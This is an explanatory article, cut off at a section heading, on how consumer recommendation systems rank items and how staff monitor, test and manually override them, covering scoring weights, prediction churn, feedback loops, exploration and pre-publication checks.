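# Monitoring and human override of recommendation and personalisation systems in consumer products

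## How recommendation systems work and where they were deployed

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, social media posts, products or songs, for a particular user. The selection usually depends on data about that user, including what they bought or watched before, and engineers call this personalisation. Companies began to build recommenders in the 1990s, when their catalogues became too long for customers to scroll through.

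A model trained on past behaviour, rather than an employee, chooses what each customer sees whenever they open the app, and two people with the same subscription get different pages. Staff cannot review these pages in advance. They have to intervene in the system that produces them, and where they can do so depends on how that system is structured.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a subscriber opens a streaming app. The app sends a request that identifies the account, the device and the time of day, and the recommender has to return a page before the subscriber notices a wait. Most services split this job into stages to save computation. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Netflix, names the traditional stages as candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. According to *RecoGEM* (2026), a paper on running such systems at scale, the early stages narrow a very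 large catalogue and the later ones score the remaining items using richer information about the user and the items.

The first stage is candidate generation, in which several generators each propose items using a simple criterion. One looks for titles similar to those the subscriber finished, another for new releases, and another for titles popular in the subscriber's country. The order of the items hardly matters yet, but an item that every generator misses cannot appear later, however well it would have scored. Eligibility rules often apply at this stage too, for example to exclude films that are not licensed in the subscriber's country.

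The ranking model then gives each candidate a score for this user. Its inputs, called features, include the user's country, the age of the item and the number of comedies the user has watched this month. The model usually makes several predictions, such as how likely the user is to press play or give a thumbs-up, and a formula combines them into the score.

In re-ranking, rules written by people adjust the sorted list. According to Wang and colleagues, Netflix's rules remove duplicates, pin certain rows to fixed positions and keep other genres out of comedy rows. A pin is a manual override because a human decision changes what is shown, regardless of the model's scores. Other services also filter for safety at this stage, or apply a demotion, which lowers an item's score so that fewer people see it but doesn't remove it.

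Next the app displays the page. How much each recommendation matters depends on its position, so a bad one in the twentieth row does little harm. On Netflix, most users who take up a recommendation find it among the first five titles of the first five rows (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*).

The app logs what it displayed and what the user did. These logs supply the training labels, which are the outcomes attached to the examples from which the model learns. Netflix derives each label from a reward. A series watched through in one night gets a higher reward than a film watched for ten minutes, and a title that the user saw and abandoned gets a negative one. In the training method that Wang and colleagues tested on subscribers, the sign of the reward determines the label and its size determines the weight of the example. These labels are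 indirect evidence of taste, because someone who does not play a film may dislike it or may never have noticed it.

Retraining means fitting the model again on newer logs. Netflix periodically trains its new model on a long history of data, and between those large runs it updates the model daily on the latest day's data mixed with a sample of older data. Netflix also often builds the page a few rows at a time, using the latest clicks as inputs, so an evening's viewing can change the next rows without retraining. In both cases, what the recommender shows affects the data it later receives, a feedback loop that ordinary software rarely has.

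Before a retrained or redesigned model reaches everyone, a company will normally run an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to either the new version or the old one and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance is the effect of the change. Offline evaluation, which checks a model's predictions against past logs, is cheaper but less reliable. *Deep learning for recommender systems*, a 2021 account from Netflix by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, reports that even very large offline gains did not always carry over to an A/B test with real members.

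Each stage offers a place to look and a place to act:

| Stage | What staff can watch | What staff can change |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate generation | Number of items each generator returns | Block or add items, switch a generator off |
| Ranking | Feature values, spread of scores | Weights in the formula, version of the model |
| Re-ranking | How often each rule applies | Pins, filters, demotions |
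| Display | Pages that a sample of users received | Serve a simpler list instead |
| Logging | Volume and type of events arriving | Keep damaged data out of training |
| Retraining | New model's results beside the old one's | Delay the release, go back to an earlier version |

### The scoring formula

On a social network a user can respond to a post in many ways, and the usual formula is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

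score = (weight of action 1 × its predicted probability) + (weight of action 2 × its predicted probability) + …

The ranking model estimates the probability of each kind of response, which differs for every pair of user and post. People at the company set the weights, which determine how much each kind of response counts. In an invented feed with three posts, for example, a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10.

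| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 |

The user sees B, then A, then C. B comes first, even though it is the least likely of the three to be liked, because the formula gives comments a high weight and B is the most likely to draw a comment, possibly an argumentative one.

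If a comment instead counts 1, the same as a like, the scores become 0.11 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.125 for C, which reverses the order to C, A, B. The model and its predictions have not changed. B ranks above A when a comment is worth more than 3 likes, and above C when it is worth more than 3.2. The data cannot show which weight is correct, because that depends on a judgement about what the service is for. Staff can revise that judgement in minutes.

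A demotion changes the same score. If a rule multiplies B's score by 0.4, the score falls from 0.34 to 0.136 and B drops to last place, but B's probabilities don't change.

Netflix sets the relative value of a play, a long play or a thumbs-up during training, through the rewards that weight the examples. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists a reweighting of these signals among the routine changes that Netflix made in early 2025. Such a change takes effect only after the model has trained on the new rewards, so it is slower than changing a weight applied to finished predictions.

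### Systems built before large language models

Amazon researchers Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York published the company's recommendation method in 2003. Amazon had been using it for six years by then, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*. Earlier systems looked for customers with similar histories, whereas Amazon's compared products. It computed a list of related items for every product and refreshed the lists daily. When a customer arrived, the system pulled up the lists for that customer's recent purchases and recommended the items that appeared repeatedly. This took much less computation, since only a small fraction of customers has bought any given product, and the slow part of the work could be done before anyone visited the site. Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million items, according to the 2003 paper as quoted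 by Best Practice AI.

Defining "related" was difficult. A plain count of joint purchases would have put Harry Potter on everyone's list, so Amazon measured how much more likely buyers of product A were to buy product B than the average customer was. This measure was flawed because people who buy A tend to buy more of everything, and Amazon took several more years to find and correct the problem. For example, suppose B accounts for one in a thousand purchases across the whole shop. A customer with 5 purchases has about a 0.5% chance of having bought B, and one with 50 purchases has about a 4.9% chance. If most buyers of A are heavy buyers like the second customer, B looks nearly ten times as popular among them as among customers like the first, even when the two products are unrelated. The corrected measure accounts for how much each customer buys, and Smith called the result a large improvement.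 Until then, nothing on the site showed that its recommendations were worse than they could have been.

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%, and the winners in 2009 adapted a technique called matrix factorisation (Kellogg Insight, *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, 2026). The technique uses a grid with a row for each user and a column for each film, in which almost all the cells are empty. It finds two much smaller tables of numbers, one describing users and one describing films, whose product approximates the filled cells. The product's values for the empty cells are the predictions.

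In 2021, Steck and colleagues described how Netflix used several algorithms to build its homepage for hundreds of millions of members. One picked the title at the top, another ordered the half-watched titles, others handled the rows meant for discovery, and another chose which rows to show. Deep neural networks, models with many layers of simple processing units, outperformed well-tuned older methods only after engineers gave them many different kinds of features. Netflix has also personalised artwork since 2017, so two subscribers may see different pictures for the same film. To choose the pictures, it used a contextual bandit, a method that keeps trying alternatives while it learns which one suits each subscriber.

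YouTube had moved to deep learning earlier. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which one network retrieves hundreds of candidate videos from the whole collection and a second ranks them. According to PyImageSearch (2023), a tutorial site, the models had about one billion parameters and were trained on hundreds of billions of examples.

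The ranking network predicts expected watch time. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog summary of the paper, calls the method weighted logistic regression. In training, each video the user clicked is weighted by the time watched, and each video the user passed over gets a weight of one. Suppose 1,000 people are shown a video, 20 click, and they watch 100 minutes in total. The model learns odds of 100 to 980, or 0.102, which is very close to the true average of 0.1 minutes watched per showing. A second video with a lurid thumbnail, also shown to 1,000 people, gets 50 clicks but only 25 minutes of viewing. Its odds are 25 to 950, or 0.026, so it ranks far lower despite having more than twice the clicks. The choice of label determines the ranking here, as the weights do in the three-post feed.

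Facebook launched News Feed in 2006 and passed two billion monthly users in 2017. News Feed eventually ranked posts from friends, groups and pages by the weighted sum described above, using predictions of likes, comments, shares and other responses.

A more elaborate model does not always make better recommendations. In 2014 a team at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, tried to fill in the grid of customers and films with a neural network. In tests it did worse than both Amazon's older item-to-item method and a plain list of the fortnight's most popular rentals. The team suspected a mistake and repeated the experiments. The network had been modelling each customer's lifelong taste, but on a given evening most people wanted something recent. When the team retrained it on viewing in date order and judged it on what customers watched in the following two weeks, it beat the item-to-item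 method two to one.

### Generative models since 2025

The newest designs use techniques from large language models. Many of them give each item a short code made of tokens, called a semantic ID, and train a model to predict the code of the item the user will choose next, as a language model predicts the next word. In principle, one such model can replace the whole cascade of generators and rankers.

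Generative models rarely choose the final recommendations by themselves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that the model commonly serves as one more source of candidates for downstream rankers. Six systems in their table of published systems work this way, at Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest, and those with a stated number supply 100 to 1,500 candidates per request. Four systems at the Chinese video company Kuaishou can fill the page without other models. When one of them showed users its own top results, it only matched the older multi-stage pipeline (+0.01% time in the app), but letting a second model choose among its candidates gave +0.54%.

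The same paper reports that tuning such models can improve their first few results while making the longer list worse. Developers often tune them with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it produces the item the user went on to choose. On a data set of office products, this raised a standard accuracy score for the first ten results from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of users whose next item was anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. Developers who evaluate only the first ten results would miss this decline, which matters when a later ranking stage depends on the longer list.

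Two recent trials went further towards full replacement. Yandex Music's production cascade had grown to more than 15 candidate generators, followed by pre-ranking and final ranking. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina and Ulianova (2026) replaced the whole cascade with one model on a large recommendation surface and report 1.41% more active users in an A/B test. Netflix tested a single model of about 200 million parameters that composes the whole homepage, though it still chose from the existing system's candidate sets. Engagement rose by 0.24%, among the largest gains from an algorithm there in recent years, and response time fell by 20%. Wang and colleagues also saw unintended shifts in the balance of displayed titles between new and established ones and between series and films.

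Recommendation systems have so far kept human-set rules as their architecture has changed. *TGR* (2026), an industrial report, adopts the design principle of replacing the cascade one piece at a time while keeping the existing safety, duplicate and business-rule filters. In the retail system described in *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (2026), existing ranking services still re-rank the generated content before a shopper sees it. Netflix enforces its rules while the model generates the page. At each step, the software blocks every row or title that a rule forbids, and to pin a row in second place, it blocks all other rows at that position. This gives a firmer guarantee than training the model to follow the rules, which Wang and colleagues say cannot ensure strict compliance.

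### How much recommendations contribute to viewing

Aridor and colleagues report that about 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations, out of some 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. The percentage dates back to a 2015 article and measures where viewing started, not what the recommendations caused. Someone who clicks on a film on the homepage might otherwise have searched for it or found something else.

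Zielnicki and colleagues tried to estimate the recommender's causal effect on engagement. They fitted a model of choice to the behaviour of two million Netflix users, with about 7,000 titles available in the United States, then simulated replacing the current recommender with others. Engagement fell by 4% with matrix factorisation, a technique from a decade earlier, by 12% with the same list of popular titles for everyone, and by 16% with titles picked at random. The "continue watching" row stayed in place throughout, which limited these falls. The results are simulated, and most of the researchers are Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, but they checked the model against an experiment that randomly altered what users saw. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what happened.

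The 12% matters for oversight because a service can fall back on a popularity list when its recommender breaks. On this estimate, most viewing would continue, but the loss would still be many times larger than what engineers gain in an ordinary quarter. Aridor and colleagues measured those gains in an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement released over 60 days. The improvements increased hours viewed by 0.37%. A fault that cancelled all of them would reduce viewing by about the same amount, which would be hard to see on a chart of total viewing.

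## Why a learned ranking behaves differently from ordinary software

A subscriber who reloads a homepage may find different films on it, and an engineer who opens the same account an hour later may see a third selection. Some of this variation comes from a random draw inside the system. The rest is fully determined by changes in the inputs, and looks random only because there are too many inputs to track. Staff investigating a complaint need to know the cause, because restoring the old inputs is enough to recreate the page only if no random draw affected it. If one did, they also need a record of the draw.

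### Random, or only hard to predict

A trained ranking model is a long formula with fixed numbers in it. Given the same features, the same version usually returns the same scores, and any differences are small. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that splits its work between processors may add in a different order each time, which can make two items with nearly equal scores change places.

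The inputs change often, though, because they include the subscriber's latest clicks, the time of day and the set of available titles. The model may change too. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that predicts clicks on Google's search adverts. It keeps training on new examples as they arrive, so the same request an hour later reaches a slightly different model.

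Operators also add randomness on purpose. A recommender that always shows the item with the highest score collects no data on how people would respond to the others, so operators have it show something else now and then. Engineers call this exploration. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy choice, in which staff set a small probability, epsilon (ε). The system picks at random from all the candidates with probability ε and otherwise shows the top-scoring item. With ten candidates and ε = 0.1, the top item appears 91% of the time (90% because of its score and 1% by chance) and each of the other nine appears 1% of the time.

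Bandit algorithms, which Netflix uses to choose artwork, explore most where they have the least data. The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus to the score of any item the system has rarely shown. Thompson sampling draws each item's score at random from the range of values plausible given the data so far.

Training is another source of randomness. A neural network starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called the seed. Saving the seed makes those numbers repeatable, but not the rest of training. Large companies divide training between many machines, and according to *Anti-Distillation* (2020), a paper on reproducibility in deep networks, even models that start from identical numbers process the examples and apply the updates in a partly random order. Each update depends on the ones before it, so a slight early difference can lead to a noticeably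 different model. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) calls this non-determinism unavoidable in modern large-scale systems.

| Source of variation | Random in the strict sense? | Can staff reproduce the result later? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exploration | Yes | If the system logged the draw |
| Starting values of the model | Yes | If someone saved the seed |
| Order of updates in parallel training | In practice, yes | Rarely in very large systems |
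| Retraining on newer data | No | If the company kept the data and the old model |
| New clicks, stock changes, time of day | No | If the system logged the inputs |

### Prediction churn

If a company trains the same model twice, the two copies can be equally accurate and still produce different predictions for individual cases. Engineers call this prediction churn. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the expected percentage of cases for which two models' predictions differ.

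Suppose two models predict whether a user will press play, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The prediction is yes or no, so the models agree when both are wrong and disagree only when exactly one is. Churn, the share of cases on which they disagree, is zero if they fail on the same cases, 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) if their errors are independent, and 20% if they never fail on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the general rule that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. Accuracy therefore sets a ceiling on churn, but engineers have to measure churn itself separately.

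Churn disrupts the work of anyone who relies on the old answers, and it also makes improvements harder to prove. Cormier and colleagues compare an old model that is 90% accurate with a new one that is 91% accurate. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes 1% of cases, so churn is 1%. Every changed answer is an improvement, and checking ten of them is enough to show the improvement. At worst, the new model corrects all of the old one's errors, which are 10% of cases, and makes new errors on another 9%. Churn is then 19%, and only 10 in 19 changed answers are improvements.

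In this worst case, Cormier and colleagues say that engineers would have to check almost 1,000 changed answers to be confident that the new model is better. That figure is optimistic by the standard of their own table. At least 527 of 1,000 changed answers must be improvements for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a model that improves 10 in every 19 will produce 526 on average, so it would pass the test only about half the time. A 95% chance of passing requires roughly 3,900 changed answers, whereas ten could establish the same one-point gain in accuracy in the best case.

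The same paper proposes training each new model to stay close to its predecessor. Where the old model was right, the training label becomes a blend of the true answer and the old model's prediction. Giving the old prediction more weight reduces churn but also makes the new model less responsive to changes that would have been improvements.

### Measurements from large systems

Google has published measurements from its production systems. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, compared pairs of models with the same configuration and training data. For each case, they calculated the relative difference by dividing the gap between the two predictions by their average, then averaged these differences over all cases. If the two models predict a 4% and a 5% chance of a click, the relative difference is 1/4.5, or 22%.

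In one advertising system, the predictions of two copies of the same neural network differed by 17% on average. Averaging the predictions of three networks, called an ensemble, reduced the difference to 12%. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its graph has a sharp corner at zero, which makes the outcome of training sensitive to the order of the updates. Shamir and Lin replaced the corner with a short curve, which reduced the difference between copies of a single network to 7.5% and made that network as accurate as the ensemble. In another system, the difference fell from 20% to 10%. According to the paper, neither more training data nor fixing the starting values removes these differences.

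Differences of this size can reorder a page. In the earlier three-post feed, post A scored 0.20 and post C scored 0.17. If a second copy of the model scored C higher by a relative difference of 17%, C would score about 0.202 and overtake A. If all of a user's predictions rose or fell together, the order would stay the same, so the measure can overstate how much a page changes. Shamir and Lin report that the smoother function reduced swapped recommendations by 6% in a content recommendation system, but they do not give the original rate.

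Anil and colleagues used the same measure on Google's search advertising model, which has billions of weights and has trained on more than 100 billion examples. They also report 17% for one network and 12% for three. Because the two papers share an author as well as these figures, they probably describe the same system and should count as one measurement. Anil and colleagues also trained the model twice, deployed both versions under similar conditions and compared how many adverts each displayed per query. A technique that keeps the average error near zero within chosen groups of cases reduced the gap between the versions by 85%.

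These differences are large compared with the improvements engineers look for. Anil and colleagues regard an accuracy gain above 0.1% as significant. An experimental model can do well in a test partly because that particular copy happened to perform well. When engineers retrain it for general release, they get a different copy, and the gain may disappear. Users notice the variation too. Shamir and Lin give the example of someone who searches for jobs, finds two attractive ones and goes back for the second, but gets a list without it.

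Ensembles may help less when the training data differ as well. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that ensembles of neural networks did not consistently reduce churn on scientific data sets. Bagging, which trains each copy on a different random sample of the data and combines the results, reduced churn in every repetition. When a recommender retrains daily, both the data and the random parts of training change.

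### Entangled inputs and undeclared consumers

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known account of why such systems are hard to maintain. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that quick solutions create later. The paper draws on experience at Google and gives no counts of how often each problem occurs, so it is useful for its explanations of how a change in one place causes trouble in another.

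Ordinary software is divided into parts with agreed boundaries, so a programmer can rewrite the part that calculates postage without touching the part that calculates tax, as long as the new version returns the right postage. A learned model has no such internal boundaries. Training sets each feature's weight in relation to all the others, so removing one feature or changing its typical values can alter the best weights for the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and it also applies to training settings and the way engineers select the data.

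Correcting a fault in one part of a system can make a learned ranking worse. Suppose a video service has a separate system that rates the quality of each video, and a fault halves every rating. The ranking model learns to double the ratings before adding a freshness score. If engineers then fix the fault, the model still doubles the ratings, so quality counts for too much relative to freshness.

| Video | Reported quality | Freshness | Score before the fix | Score after the quality ratings double |
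|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |

The quality team repairs its fault, and A overtakes B. Both systems are now working as their owners intended, but the ranking gives quality twice the influence that the data supported, and will keep doing so until someone retrains the model. As a precaution, the company can keep a frozen copy of the old ratings and switch to the new ones only after testing, but the copy gradually goes out of date and the company has to maintain several versions.

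Data dependencies of this kind are harder to find than code dependencies. A compiler can list every part of a program that calls a given function, but few tools did the same for data when Sculley and colleagues were writing. They describe a shop that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a feature in its model. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old number for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and recommendations of those products get worse.

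Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues call these teams undeclared consumers. In a streaming company, for example, the marketing team might find the ranking scores in a log and email each subscriber about every film that scores above 0.7. If the ranking team then improves its model but the new version gives lower scores overall, the order on the homepage may get better while the emails stop. Restricting access to the scores would reveal who depends on them, since each team would have to ask for access.

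Rules written by staff can fail for the same reason. A rule that hides every post with a predicted spam probability above 0.8 is based on the scores the model gave when staff chose that threshold. After retraining, the same posts may score 0.75, and the unchanged rule will no longer hide them. Staff therefore need to check any manual control that relies on a model's scores whenever the model changes.

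The paper is more than ten years old, and companies have since built many tools for tracking features and models. These tools had not eliminated the manual work by the time of *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine learning engineers. The researchers had expected running a deployed model to need less human intervention than developing one, but found it just as iterative and manual. Engineers described using on-call rotations and hand-written rules to keep their systems working.

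### Why a ranking has no answer key

A test of ordinary software compares the result with a specification. If a basket contains items at £12 and £8, the total before postage must be £20, and any other figure is a fault. No specification gives the correct order of films for each subscriber's homepage. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning precisely where they cannot write down the desired behaviour without relying on data.

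A user's response to one recommendation doesn't show whether the model's prediction was right. If the model gives a film a 10% chance of a click and the subscriber ignores it, the prediction may still have been correct. Predictions have to be checked over many cases. Of 1,000 independent predictions of 10%, about 100 should lead to clicks, and a result outside roughly 80 to 120 would be suspicious. Passing this check doesn't show that the ranking is good, because a model that predicted the average click rate for every film would also pass, even though its ranking would be useless. The order also depends on the weights in the scoring formula, which staff choose.

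Some parts of the page have a specification. Staff can state that no film may appear twice in a row, that unlicensed titles must not appear and that the page must load within a time limit, and they can test these rules as they would in any other program. They can't test in the same way whether the permitted titles are in a good order.

A recommender can fail silently, giving worse recommendations without producing any errors. A ranking model that receives blanks in place of old product numbers will usually still return a score for each product. The server then sorts the scores and delivers a full page on time, so alarms for crashes, error messages and slow responses don't go off. Amazon's measure of related products was flawed and failed in this way, going uncorrected for several years.

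*Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021), a talk for reliability engineers, uses an invented case to show how such an investigation might go. Underwood led the group responsible for machine learning reliability at Google. On a warm spring day at an online yarn shop, the finance team reports that revenue is down, and customers have been complaining about "weird" search results for several days. No automatic alarm has gone off. An engineer finds that the model's settings are stable, that it has trained on new data and that there are no serving errors. She and a colleague compare 100,000 queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that the queries have changed. Customers want lighter yarn because of the warm weather, but the main supplier of light yarn has run out. The recommender can only offer what is in stock, so it offers odd substitutes.

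The model in this story was working properly, but the staff learned this only by ruling out other causes one at a time. Underwood concludes that model quality is hard to monitor and that "many incidents are detected first in public". Shankar and a co-author, who propose a system for observing deployed models, cite difficulties including the lack of real-time feedback on predictions and silent failures, which can occur at any stage of the pipeline. A recommender receives clicks within seconds, but they are only indirect evidence of quality.

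Churn makes faults even harder to detect. If two fault-free copies of a model differ by 17% on average, a change in predictions after retraining does not by itself indicate a fault, and a fault that changes predictions by 5% could easily go unnoticed among those differences. Operators have to look for patterns across many users, using drift measures and trials on a small share of traffic, rather than compare individual pages.

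### How a ranking creates its own evidence

A simple model shows how far a recommender's feedback loop can distort the evidence it learns from. Suppose a shop has two equally good items, A and B, with one click each. Each new click goes to an item with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far, as would happen if the shop displayed items in proportion to past clicks and customers clicked on whatever they saw. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

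The first new click is equally likely to go to either item. If A gets it, A has two of the three clicks, so its chance of getting the next one is 2/3. The possible results after two new clicks are:

| First click | Second click | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| A | B | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B | A | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B | B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

A therefore gains two clicks with probability 1/3, one click with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and none with probability 1/3.

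The same holds for any number of new clicks, n. Suppose A gets k clicks and B gets n − k, in a particular order. Whatever that order is, the numerators of the fractions are 1, 2, …, k for A's clicks and 1, 2, …, n − k for B's, and the denominators are 2, 3, …, n + 1. The probability of the sequence is therefore k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(n + 1), which doesn't depend on k, so every total for A from 0 to n is equally likely. As clicks accumulate, each new one changes A's share less, so the share settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

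There is thus a 50% chance that one of these two equally good items ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks, and a 20% chance that one ends up with more than nine tenths. If customers had chosen by tossing a coin, A's share after 1,000 clicks would be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. An analyst who saw only the shop's log would find thousands of clicks for one item and conclude that customers prefer it. A standard significance test would support that conclusion, because it assumes that each click is independent of the others.

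If each item begins with ten clicks instead of one, the chance that either ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks falls from 50% to about 2%. An operator can therefore limit the damage by showing new items evenly at first. But if the shop shows only the current leader and customers click only on what they see, the item that gets the first new click also gets all later ones.

Real customers have tastes of their own, and researchers have used simulations to study how these interact with a recommender. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) repeatedly trained a recommender on the choices of simulated users. Poor recommendations made an item's popularity vary widely from one run to the next, much as A's share does in the urn.

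Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop's effect on users. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items were added at each step. Users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, but they favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had its appeal multiplied by 0.16. The researchers compared six ways of ordering items, including a popularity list, matrix factorisation, a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true tastes, and ran each simulation with ten random seeds. In one version the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and in the other it retrained at every step after the first ten. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool whose developers rebuilt the experiment, gives the original's length as 100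 steps, which makes 1,000 items.

In the simulation, the loop made users behave more alike, and repeated retraining strengthened this effect without a matching increase in how much users benefited from their choices. Users whose behaviour converged most tended to benefit least. Their tastes didn't change, so the cause was the order in which they saw the items. The results depend on how much attention the researchers assumed users pay to rank, although they report similar findings with other settings. The experiment shows that a loop can do this kind of harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm a particular service is doing.

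Users' tastes may also change in response to recommendations. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study from DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item can rise or fall each time the item appears. They call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens under mild conditions. It is enough that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling further when it is below that level. If there is also a limit on how much interest can change at each step, and interest far enough from its starting point keeps moving away by at least a fixed amount per step on average, it never comes back.

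In this theory, the recommender mainly affects how fast degeneration happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five items at a time for 5,000 steps, averaging the results over 30 runs. Interest in an item rose after a click and fell by the same amount when the item was shown but not clicked. Systems with perfect knowledge of the user degenerated fastest, followed by Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method. Random selection was slowest, but it also degenerated eventually. The main objection is that people get bored, and a user whose enthusiasm fades after the tenth cookery video does not satisfy the conditions of the proof. Jiang and colleagues accept that how users' interests develop is typically unknown.

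### Exploration and randomised holdouts

Exploration weakens the loop in the urn, but slowly. Suppose a fraction ε of clicks follows a coin toss instead of past shares. If A has a share x of the clicks, its chance of getting the next one is (1 − ε)x + ε/2, which is closer to one half than x is. A's share therefore approaches 50% in the long run, however small ε is. The average distance from 50% shrinks in proportion to the number of clicks raised to the power −ε. With ε = 0.1, halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many clicks. If A has 80% of the first 100 clicks, it will still have about 65% on average after 100,000.

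The operator can learn the truth much sooner by keeping the random clicks separate. Among 1,000 clicks that followed a coin toss, A's share will almost always be close to 50%, whatever its share in the main log. A randomised holdout uses this idea. Chance decides what appears for a small share of users or positions on the page, and the operator records those results separately. Sculley and colleagues recommend adding some randomness and shielding part of the data from the model's influence. Judging by the urn example, shielding data appears to be more informative for a given amount of randomness.

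A holdout also helps engineers test new models. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes earlier research by Jadidinejad and colleagues, who used a data set from random displays to study the effect of the loop. They found a strong correlation between a recommender that collects data and any new model that engineers train or evaluate on that data. If the old system favoured popular items, the log contains mostly responses to them, so a new model that also favours them will look better than it should.

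Most users would rather not see random films, so random recommendations reduce engagement. If the reduction is 16%, as Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for Netflix, giving random pages to 1% of users would lower total engagement by about 0.16%. Giving them to 5% would lower it by 0.8%, more than twice what Netflix gained from 60 days of improvements. An operator can limit the loss by randomising only a few positions, or by choosing at random among items that already score well, but it then learns less about the rest of the catalogue.

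Exploration is also less reliable when people's tastes respond to what they see. Jiang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the scores usually slows the shift in tastes, but can speed it up by helping the system find the items a user is most susceptible to. They recommend a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the operator can limit how often it shows a user the same item. A video-sharing service can do this more easily than a shop with a fixed range of products.

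### What ordinary software already had

Engineers who run large services already deal with non-determinism. Messages between servers arrive in varying order, two programs try to update the same record at once, and a slow reply causes a server to send its request again. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. Most of the outages had more to do with the work being spread over many machines than with machine learning. Much of what keeps a recommender running is therefore ordinary engineering. However, the review covers outages, so it would have missed failures that nobody noticed.

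Ordinary software can have feedback loops too. A bestseller list only counts sales and sorts products by them, but customers buy what is on the list, and their purchases keep it there. Ordinary software can also be wrong without crashing, such as when a shop's system charges an outdated tax rate.

When two results disagree, staff can conclude less about a learned ranking than about ordinary software. If a payment system charges £40 for a basket and then £50 for the same basket at the same prices, at least one charge is wrong and there is a fault to look for. But if two copies of a ranking model put the same films in different orders, both may be equally accurate and free of faults. When a learned ranking does get worse, the cause may be a changed line of code, another team's data or the model's own earlier rankings.

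Mistakes in a learned ranking are also harder to undo than mistakes in ordinary software. Rolling an ordinary program back to its previous version restores its earlier behaviour, apart from any records the faulty version altered. Rolling back a ranking model restores the earlier scores, but the log still contains the clicks people made on the faulty model's pages, and the next model will learn from them unless someone removes them.

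## Monitoring the data and the model

Stopping a faulty ranking model before publication takes less work than cleaning up the log afterwards. Some failures produce no error message, so operators have to check the training data, the finished model and the values the model receives while serving.

In 2017, Netflix described how it monitored its recommendation models before and after publishing them. Before publishing a newly trained model, it checked the number of training samples, the distribution of the features, the model's score on held-out data and how much the model had changed from the last one. An alarm at this stage could stop publication and leave the previous model in service. While a model was serving, Netflix looked for impossible values, a model or inputs that were too old, and unusual distributions of scores.

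### Before publication

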